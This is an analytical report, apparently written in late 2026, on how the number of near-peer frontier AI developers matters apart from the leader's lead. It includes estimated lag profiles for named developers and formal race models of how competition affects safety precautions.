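# How the number of near-peer AI developers matters apart from the size of the leader's lead

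## The lead and the number of close rivals are two different quantities

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and few organisations can train them. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were level at the top of the capability index run by the research group Epoch AI, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*). Nineteen days later, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, held a new record on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in the same newsletter). In this report, a developer is an organisation that can train its own frontier systems. The term excludes companies that rent access to someone else's model and governments that only regulate developers or buy from them.

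Arguments about AI strategy often describe the field with a single number, the distance between the leader and the second-place developer. The number of developers close behind the leader can change independently of that distance. A leader three months ahead of one rival has the same lead as a leader three months ahead of many, but the two may face different problems.

### What a lead is good for

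Many writers expect the first developer of very advanced AI to collect most of the benefits. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *AI race* calls this a winner-take-all structure and draws the usual conclusion that the prize is big enough to tempt teams to improve their chances by relaxing safety precautions.

A lead eases the temptation to skip safety work because it gives the developer time. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that making an AI system controllable takes six months of extra work, which can start only once the rest of the system is fully functional. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose first place to a less careful team, but a team with a year's lead could do it and still finish first. Bostrom also considers a safety measure that reduces performance, such as one that makes a safe system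 run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer with some slack can accept the slow system until better methods remove the handicap or until it has arranged wider coordination.

The same reasoning turns up inside the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, guesses that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he adds that the company has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. (That is a company's account of itself, but it does show how people there think of a lead: as something one can spend.)

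Others want to use the time a lead provides to act. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. If so, a lead is the period when only one side has superintelligence.

Some people doubt that safety and speed trade off so neatly. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, includes comments by Miles Brundage, who pointed out that customers may reward careful firms, and that systems built for long and close interaction with people may need safety to work well. To the extent that he is right, a lead adds less to safety than it seems to, because developers would do much of the safety work anyway.

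### Agreements, halts and decisive acts

A developer that wants more time than its lead gives it has to either persuade its rivals to wait or stop them.

Persuasion produces agreements, which are commitments by several developers or states to limit what they build or how fast they build it. The White House accord of September 2026 comes close to being one. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting. On these accounts, though, the firms promised to check what they build, not to build less or more slowly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".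 Amodei's September proposal fits the definition better. Frontier companies in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones, so each step would bring in more parties.

A halt is a stop, for a stated time, in building more capable systems. One developer can halt without any agreement, and several developers can agree to go slower without any of them halting. Amodei wants limits on pace, but he writes that pacing does not mean halting model training, and he considers a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, went further in July 2026 and proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing down research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even a slowdown that long need not include a halt. A holdout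 is a capable developer that stays outside an agreement or a halt.

A decisive act is a step by one actor that leaves all others unable to build dangerous AI, whether or not they consent. The idea is related to Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes from his 2014 book as a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". A decisive act is one use of such an advantage, and it need not go as far as domination.

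Nobody has carried out such an act, so people argue about hypotheticals. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), another post from the same reading group, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by attacking Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing, and that if it had lost a few cities it would more likely have overrun the rest of Europe. Even this disputed case involved only one rival.

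### Lag, lead and the near-peer count

A developer's lag is the number of months it would need, at its current pace, to match the leader's present capability. The leader's own lag is 0. At its current pace, a rival with a three-month lag would catch up in three months only if the leader stopped improving, and leaders normally keep improving.

Some published measurements instead give the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took models whose trained weights anyone can download and looked up how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the figure was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Such a figure equals the lag only if the follower now advances as fast as the leader did over that period. If a developer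 is at a level the leader passed three months ago and advances at half that pace, its lag is six months.

Raschka also measures models, which don't improve after release, rather than developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed. Moonshot was presumably working on a better model during that time. Counting private models on either side would change the figures again.

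Now list every developer's lag in order, starting with the leader's 0. That list is the lag profile. The lead is its second entry, in other words the lag of the runner-up. A near-peer is a developer whose lag falls within a stated window (six months, unless another window is given), and the near-peer count N(w) is the number of developers, leaving out the leader, whose lag is at most w months. In symbols, with the lags written as 0 = L₀ ≤ L₁ ≤ L₂ ≤ … :

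lead = L₁

N(w) = the number of developers i ≥ 1 with Lᵢ ≤ w

The lead is the smallest window at which N(w) is above zero, so knowing N(w) for every window determines the lead. But a lead of three months implies only that N(w) is 0 for every window shorter than three months and that N(3) is at least 1. It does not determine the exact value of N(3) or the count for any longer window.

Two hypothetical worlds have the same lead but different numbers of close rivals. The sparse world has three developers, with lags of 0, 3 and 12 months. The crowded world has five, with lags of 0, 3, 4, 5 and 12 months. The lead is three months in both, so a leader that looked only at second place could not tell them apart. But N(6), the number of rivals within six months of the leader, is 1 in the sparse world and 3 in the crowded one.

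A leader can have a long lead even when many rivals are bunched together behind it. In a third world, the distant-pack world, the lags are 0, 12, 12, 13 and 13 months, so the leader is a year ahead of four rivals that are within a month of one another.

| World | Lag profile (months) | Lead | N(3) | N(6) | N(12) | N(13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0, 3, 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Crowded | 0, 3, 4, 5, 12 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
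| Distant pack | 0, 12, 12, 13, 13 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The distant-pack world has the fewest rivals of the three within a six-month window, but it ties with the crowded world for the most when the window is 13 months, and half of its rivals enter the count only in the last month. A count therefore means little without its window, which should match the length of the work the leader needs to do. For Bostrom's six months of control work, the right count is N(6), the number of rivals who would reach the leader's level by the time the work was done if the leader stood still. On the same assumption, four rivals would catch up with the leader of the distant pack during a project of a year and a half, and its lead would be gone.

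The lead and the count also change for different reasons. A new developer that enters in fourth place raises the count without changing the lead. If the developers in third and fourth place then merge, and the merged firm is no faster than the better of the two, the count falls again and the lead still doesn't change. The lead can also change without the count. If the runner-up in the sparse world speeds up until the lags are 0, 1 and 12, the lead shrinks by two-thirds, but N(6) is still 1.

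Some causes affect both the size of the lead and the number of close rivals. One is openness, the subject of Bostrom's paper. When developers publish their code and methods, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the leader, and the runner-up is likely to be closer too. *Why Open Source?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, models the same mechanism from the perspective of the team that publishes, which gains outside contributions to its model while its competitors gain access to it. This overlap probably helps explain why people so often treat the two quantities as one.

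### How the count got folded into the lead

AI researchers have considered the number of competitors for more than a decade. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses separate symbols for the two quantities, n for the number of teams and Δ for the gap between the top two. But when all teams know each other's capabilities, n matters in the model only because more teams make a small Δ more likely.

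Bostrom's book came out the following year. *Superintelligence 28* summarizes the book's chapter on collaboration, which says that a "race dynamic" can arise if multiple projects are close to developing AI and the first will reap substantial benefits, and that all sides may sacrifice safety as a result. "Multiple" and "close" are separate conditions, but the summary draws a single conclusion from both together.

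Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness comes closest to distinguishing the lead from the number of close rivals, but then combines them. Bostrom expects openness to produce a larger number of actors with near state-of-the-art AI, and in the next sentence he calls this a "tightening of the competitive situation". The effects he lists under that label depend on different things. One close rival is enough to take away a leader's option of pausing or of using a slower, safer system, so a leader with only one close rival already has both problems.

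But Bostrom also makes three claims about the number of rivals that don't depend on a figure for the lead. He writes that a large enough pool of near-frontier competitors will probably contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that a larger pool is harder to coordinate. He adds that with technologies that favour attack over defence, such as a cheaply engineered microorganism, the chance of avoiding disaster seems to fall as more independent actors get access.

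Much later analysis assumes only two competitors, so the number of rivals never varies. RAND, the American research organisation, has modelled competition over artificial general intelligence as a contest between two economies and tracked the gaps between them. Aschenbrenner's chapter likewise describes a race between the free world and China. This simplification is fair if the only race that matters is between two governments, each of which can act for its companies, but it fails if companies within one country are also racing each other.

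Amodei discussed both quantities in a ChinaTalk interview after the Chinese company DeepSeek came to wide attention. He counted three to five American companies that could make frontier or near-frontier models, and now one in China. When asked about racing a moment later, he said he worried about the United States and China being equal. DeepSeek's arrival added one company to his count, but that alone doesn't show whether the margin between first and second place changed.

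The lead is three months in both the sparse and the crowded world, so comparing them isolates the effect of the number of close rivals. Do developers take less care over safety when the leader has three near-peers instead of one, even though second place is no closer? Do agreements and halts become harder to reach and keep, and how much delay do they achieve if the fourth-place developer doesn't join? Does a decisive act become harder, because whoever attempts it must stop three close rivals in time, or more likely, because more developers are in a position to try?

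## Counting near-peers in late 2026

Researchers infer a developer's lag from test scores, release dates and sometimes the computing power used to build a model, and their methods give different enough results to change the near-peer count. Figures available at the start of December 2026 suggest that two developers were probably within three months of the leader, about six within six months, and at least nine within a year, though only the first two can be identified with reasonable confidence.

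### How researchers estimate a lag

Most estimates start from a composite index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, computes version 5 of its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each get a quarter of the weight. A weighted average is easy to understand, but the firm replaces a benchmark with a harder one once the best models can do nearly all of its tasks, and scores from before and after the change can't be compared.

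The firm also publishes a Progress Index to compare models over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an item response theory estimate. In the simplest form of this method, which comes from educational testing, each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty b, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)). The method can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* serves the same purpose.

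Raschka's look-back comparison uses release dates to convert score gaps into months. On 3 December, Raschka put Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 on the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 and Amazon's Ergo at 323.

The trouble with looking back is that the frontier moves in steps, so a tiny difference in score can become a large difference in time. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150.00 in August 2025, and the next big step up was Gemini 3 Pro's 153.45 in November. In April 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94, and Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.16. Z.ai's model falls just short of GPT-5 and so comes out about eight months behind, while Alibaba's is just above GPT-5 and comes out about five months behind. The scores differ by 0.22 points, and Epoch's error range for each model is more than nine points wide. (Overlapping ranges don't make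 two models equal, because some of the error may affect both. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a revision that lets Epoch compare models directly.)

The evaluator METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and puts open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, about 4.4 months behind closed ones. That is a look-back figure, but it can be converted into a lag using Mozilla's doubling times, which are 5.5 months for closed models' horizons and 3.9 months for open models'. Closed models go through 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 doublings in 4.4 months. If open models keep up their faster pace, they need 0.8 × 3.9 ≈ 3.1 months for the same growth, which is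 the lag.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the weakest guide to which developers are near-peers. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the following January, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 86 times fewer. Yet the two models have nearly the same score (147.4 and 148.2). Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if it is several times too high, a ranking by compute would put Moonshot much further back than its test results do.

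### Hidden models and copied ones

All of these methods depend on models that outsiders can test. Siegler (2026) wrote in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back or were doing so. Such delays distort the measured lags between developers only if some wait longer than others before release. If the leader keeps its models internal for h₁ months and a follower for h₂, the true look-back gap is the measured one plus h₁ − h₂. For example, a follower that seems three months behind is really six months behind if it releases after one month and the leader releases after four.

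Hidden work can also make a rival look weaker than it is. Google went more than seven months without releasing a large proprietary model. The one it released on 30 September scored 23 points higher than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That tied Google with OpenAI's best model. Google had done the work over the preceding months, so a count of near-peers on 29 September would have missed it.

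Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, causes a different problem, because a distilled model can score well even if its developer could not have reached that level alone. If the leader then stopped releasing models, that developer would progress more slowly and fall further behind. In an April 2026 article listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Anson Ho asks whether Chinese and open-model companies can compete with the frontier through means such as distillation and talent.

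Some evidence suggests that public scores make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public data but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Distillation or tuning models to the public tests could produce that pattern, and the comparison can't separate the two.

### A lag profile for 3 December 2026

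Anthropic's best model led the Intelligence Index with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

OpenAI had gained five points in the ten weeks since the firm tested GPT-6 Astra, so at that pace it would need about six weeks to gain the three points it still lacked. Google had gained about 11 points in seven weeks, and at that pace it would need less than three weeks to gain the four it lacked. That pace probably overstates Google's usual rate of progress, since it follows the long gap. At its average pace from February to September, Google would need five or six weeks. Both companies are therefore around a month behind,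 and either could be the true runner-up.

Even first place is unstable. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on the Intelligence Index in early September. Google led briefly in late October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and Anthropic was ahead by mid-November. The order also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index, but behind it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in late November on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks.

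Moonshot's position shows how arbitrary a window can be. Anthropic reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1 September, so on 3 December Moonshot missed the three-month window by two days. Amazon was inside the six-month window by six days. If Moonshot gains on the frontier as fast as open models do in Mozilla's fit, its lag shrinks from 3.1 months to about 2.2, and it counts as a near-peer on the three-month window.

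Meta and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok, listed as xAI in older records) are harder to place. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 54 on its coding-agent index, against 62 for the leaders, while Grok 4.6 was two points behind GPT-6 Astra on a test of business workflows. In late October, newer models from both companies beat Gemini 4 Carbon on long office projects, although Carbon scored higher than both on the overall index. But when version 5 of that index came out on 27 October, no model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI scored above 50, the best of them scoring exactly that, while a model OpenAI had had since early September scored 57. Unless Artificial Analysis had yet to test their best models, or they have released much better ones since, Meta and SpaceXAI are at least about three months behind. The upper estimate of five months is a guess.

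The evidence for the remaining developers is older or thinner. Alibaba was about five months behind in April, by the fragile calculation above. DeepSeek's V3.2 was more than seven months behind when it came out in December 2025, and in October 2026 DeepSeek's best model scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. The French developer Mistral must be more than three months behind on its downloadable models, because Kimi led all downloadable models on the Progress Index. Mistral is probably much further behind than that.

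| Developer | Estimated lag (months) | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | Leader on most overall indices |
| OpenAI | 1 to 1.5 | Good |
| Google | 0.5 to 1.5 | Good |
| Moonshot | 3.1 | Good for released models |
| Meta | 3 to 5 | Rough |
| SpaceXAI | 3 to 5 | Rough |
| Amazon | 5.8 | Good for released models |
| Alibaba | 5 to 8 | Rough, from an April model |
| DeepSeek | 7 to 9 | Rough |
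| Mistral | 6 to 12 | Mostly a guess |

The lead in this profile is about a month. N(3) is 2, N(6) is 6, or 7 if Alibaba has held its April position, and N(12) is 9. Including Z.ai would raise N(12) to 10, and the Intelligence Index chart lists several more companies that might also count toward it, among them Tencent, Xiaomi and Thinking Machines.

### How far the count moves with the measure

The October change from version 4.3 to version 5 of the Intelligence Index widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had tied with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version, fell seven points behind it. These shifts came from the firm's new tests, since the models had not changed. Version 5 also can't show when the new gaps opened, because it covers only the newest models, as Globaia noted when it switched its own chart to Epoch's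 index.

Epoch's estimates for open-weight models also differ by subject. The overall gap was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap for hacking and related skills in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Someone worried about cyberattacks would therefore have excluded the open-weight developers from N(6).

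The table below takes the December profile and varies the assumptions. Its last row adds four months to the lags of Moonshot, Amazon, DeepSeek and Mistral, which is the difference between public and private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*

| Method | N(3) | N(6) | N(12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December profile | 2 | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| Chinese and open-weight developers catch up at Mozilla's rate | 3 | 7 to 9 | 9 |
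| Open-weight developers are four months further back | 2 | 4 or 5 | 7 to 9 |

OpenAI and Google appear in every cell. Most of the disagreement is over N(6), which is unfortunate because six months is how long Bostrom supposed control work would take.

Extrapolating such gaps is even riskier. Earlier in the year, in *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend in one index and calculated that the lag of open-weight models would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. His figures for earlier launches show no obvious trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

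### Counting states, and counting by size

If each state counts as one developer, with the lag of its best company, the field shrinks to about two. The United States leads, China is about three months behind through Moonshot, and France is a distant third through Mistral. N(6) falls from six or seven to one, and the lead grows from one month to three, because OpenAI and Google now count as part of the leader. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, and adds that a wider group of Chinese developers now matches DeepSeek's advances. The growth of that group would not affect a count by state.

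The boundaries between companies are not always clear either. Microsoft and Amazon each hold large stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, as Siegler points out, while trying to build frontier models of their own.

Economists who study market concentration often prefer an "effective number" of firms, which gives large firms more weight. If sᵢ is developer i's share of some total, the effective number is 1/Σsᵢ². Suppose four developers hold 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of the available computing power. The squared shares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. With four equal shares, it would be exactly 4.

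This measure is useful for describing who controls the chips, but it can mislead about a race. If ten developers with shares of 0.01 each replaced the smallest developer, the effective number would rise only from 3.3 to 3.4, although there would be 13 developers instead of four. Kimi K2.5 suggests that a developer with little compute can be close behind the leader in capability, yet such a rival would add almost nothing to the effective number. The measure can also overstate the number of close rivals, since four developers with a quarter of the compute each have an effective number of 4 whether they are two weeks or two years apart.

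### When the lead and the count move together

Whether a crowded field also means a short lead depends on how capabilities are distributed. Suppose n developers each independently draw a random capability, measured in months of progress.

In the first case, every value between 0 and a ceiling µ is equally likely. The n draws, one per developer, cut the interval into n + 1 pieces, and by symmetry each piece has the same expected length, µ/(n + 1). The lead is the piece between the best and second-best draws, so the expected lead is µ/3 with two developers and µ/21 with twenty. The expected number of rivals within a distance d of the leader is nδ − δⁿ, where δ = d/µ, and this rises with n.

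In the second case, capabilities have no ceiling and follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. The leader's expected margin over the second-best developer is 1/λ, however good the second-best is, because the amount by which an exponential value exceeds any threshold has the same distribution. Adding developers therefore doesn't shrink the expected lead, but it does increase the expected number of rivals within 1/λ of the leader. With n developers, that number is (e − 1) − e(1 − 1/e)ⁿ, which is 0.63 for two developers and approaches 1.72 as n grows. It levels off because some new developers take the lead and leave the others further behind.

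| Developers (n) | Lead, with ceiling | Rivals within 0.2µ | Lead, no ceiling | Rivals within 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | µ/3 | 0.36 | 1/λ | 0.63 |
| 5 | µ/6 | 1.00 | 1/λ | 1.44 |
| 10 | µ/11 | 2.00 | 1/λ | 1.69 |
| 20 | µ/21 | 4.00 | 1/λ | 1.72 |

A ceiling fits reasonably well if everyone uses the same methods and nobody can get far beyond them, while the exponential case fits better if one developer sometimes makes a discovery the others lack. Real developers don't draw independently, since they copy one another and buy the same chips, and a single lag profile isn't enough to determine which case is closer. But anyone who infers a short lead from a large number of developers is assuming something like the ceiling.

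### What makes the field more or less crowded

Training cost keeps most organisations out. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counted only four substantive providers of closed models in its review of 2025, compared with a much larger field of open-weight developers. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run position of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because companies need real revenue to keep investing. Closed developers may also pull away where they can train directly on user feedback, which a company with few users can't copy.

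Cost can reduce the number of near-peers without bankrupting any developer. According to Siegler, the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Siegler suspects that their companies' stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI make this easier to say.

The price of any given level of performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to Epoch research summarized in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026). Cheaper computation also helps the leader, so it doesn't necessarily bring followers closer to the leader. It mainly lowers the cost of reaching a level the leader has already passed, which should raise N(12) more than N(3).

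Chip supply matters most for the Chinese developers in the profile. The same newsletter reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain and that, judging by trade data, about $3 billion of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia. Tighter chip controls would presumably put Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek further behind. That could leave several developers more than six or twelve months behind the leader without changing its one-month lead over OpenAI and Google.

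Open weights and published methods, by contrast, tend to increase the number of near-peers. A company that only adapts a downloaded model doesn't count as a developer, but it can study the design, generate training data with the model and hire people who already know how to run it. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten open-weight designs from January and February 2026 alone. One was a 400-billion-parameter model from Arcee AI, an American start-up that Raschka had not been following before.

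## How more racers change the care each one takes

Several formal models bear on whether developers take less care when more rivals are close behind but the lead stays the same. Their results conflict, mostly because the models rest on different assumptions about what racers know about one another and whose carelessness can cause a disaster.

### The 2013 race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, n teams (the leader and n − 1 rivals) compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

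A team can gain at most one point of score by dropping all its precautions, so µ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. At µ = 1, even the weakest team could make up its deficit by being reckless enough, but at µ = 10 most differences in ability are too large for that.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing its choice alone.

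**Nobody knows any capability, including their own.** This is less odd than it sounds, since an organisation can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard AI is or which approach will work. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s to it and letting a rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so the gain is es · ε/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, so it comes to ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

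s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). More teams make the race more dangerous because each pays for its own carelessness less often, while the benefit of cutting a corner stays the same.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x is the strongest with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The more rivals there are, the more a small gain in score improves that chance in proportion. In equilibrium the team chooses

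s(x) = x/K, up to a maximum of 1, where K = 1 + e(n − 1)

Weaker teams take less care and accept more risk. Averaged over the winner's capability, the risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

**Everybody knows every capability.** The strongest team wins, but only if it keeps its safety low enough to make overtaking unattractive. Suppose the runner-up is Δ behind. To win, it would have to set its own safety just below s − Δ, and its payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

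s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1

This formula doesn't depend on n, the number of teams. Teams in third place and below are further behind than the runner-up, so they have even less reason to try. If the model is right and the developers know where they stand, a leader with the same lead takes exactly as much care with many rivals as with few. Before anyone knows the capabilities, the number of teams still matters because the expected lead is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows. The average risk is then 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), as long as µ is no larger than e.

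With e = µ = 1, the risks of disaster are as follows.

| Teams (n) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 20 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The last two columns agree, but for different reasons. Under private information, every team lowers its safety at any given level of ability when more rivals join. Under public information, risk rises only because leads get shorter. With a lead of one third, the risk is 67% whether there are two teams or twenty.

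### When more teams make the race safer

Adding teams can reduce the risk under private information if ability matters a lot (µ = 10) and enmity is moderate (e = 0.5).

| Teams (n) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.75% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.04% | 11.7% |
| 8 | 0% | 0.02% | 17.8% |
| 20 | 0% | 9.3% | 37.2% |

Under private information, only teams with a capability below K take risks. With two teams, K is 1.5, so a disaster requires both teams to be below 1.5 out of 10. The chance of that is 0.15², or 2.25%. The winner then causes a disaster one time in three, so the overall chance of a disaster is 0.75%. With five teams, K rises to 3, so more of them take risks. But a team that takes risks wins only if all five are below 3, which happens 0.24% of the time.

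The effect doesn't last, because K keeps rising with n. At twenty teams K is 10.5, above the highest possible capability, so even the best team cuts corners on safety. The risk is lowest at eight teams and rises after that.

The dip is not much reassurance, because it requires developers to know nothing about their rivals' strength, and they can all test one another's released models. They can't see unreleased work, such as the progress Google made in the months before September 2026, so developers in late 2026 are somewhere between the private and the public case. Suppose a leader believes it is three months ahead of every rival, but each rival has an independent 10% chance of having a hidden model that puts it level. The chance that the leader has no lead is then 10% with one rival and 27% with three. The number of rivals drops out of the public-information formula only if the lead is known.

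It also assumes that the strongest team is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption for a race between two states. In its model, a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its performance, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how steeply. At low decisiveness, the weaker state often wins by luck. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public information is safer than private information except when decisiveness is high, because states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are level cut safety drastically.

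Emery-Xu and colleagues model only two states, so they can't vary the number of racers, but luck can make that number matter. If the third-placed developer has some chance of winning, its presence matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a contest of the same general kind, in which each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by about 1.08. If each lag in the sparse and crowded worlds is treated as the delay with which a developer would arrive, the leader wins 45% of the time in the sparse world (lags of 0, 3 and 12 months) and only 28% in the crowded one (0, 3, 4, 5 and 12), with the same three-month lead. In the 2013 model, a team's carelessness harms it only when it wins. With this kind of luck, the gain from a small speed-up relative to that harm is roughly proportional to the leader's chance of losing, which rises from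 55% to 72%. The temptation to cut corners therefore grows by about a third, even though everyone knows the lead.

### Contests and patent races

In economists' standard model of a contest, named after Gordon Tullock, n players compete for a prize worth V, and each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A player who spends x against rivals who spend y in total expects to gain V · x/(x + y) − x. If the players are identical, each spends V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n.

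| Players (n) | Effort per player, share of V | Total effort, share of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

As the field grows, each player puts in less effort, but total effort rises. (The total equals the no-information risk at e = µ = 1, but this is a coincidence of the algebra, since one measures spending and the other measures danger.) If effort means rushing, the effect of more developers on safety depends on whether danger comes from the most hurried developer or from everyone's combined hurry.

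In models of patent races, whether more rivals lead each firm to spend more or less on research can depend on when firms pay for it. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), firms pay at the start, and a firm that spends more makes the discovery sooner on average. When another firm enters, each firm is less likely to win and so spends less, but the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking for it. A year later, the economists Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed the model so that firms pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. In their version, each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals, because the race ends sooner and the firm doesn't have to keep up the higher spending for long.

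AI developers both commit money to data centres years ahead, as in Loury's model, and pay salaries and running costs for as long as the race lasts. So patent-race theory doesn't firmly predict whether each developer speeds up when another enters. It also leaves out safety, which extra spending might harm or improve.

Competition for customers can instead make firms more careful. *Superintelligence 28* included the suggestion that customers may reward careful firms, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) develops a version of this idea for firms that build on a common provider's technology. Competition leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But it also cuts the profits that pay for the investment, which limits the benefit. The argument is more convincing for faults that customers notice than for a rare catastrophe that harms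 customers and non-customers alike.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

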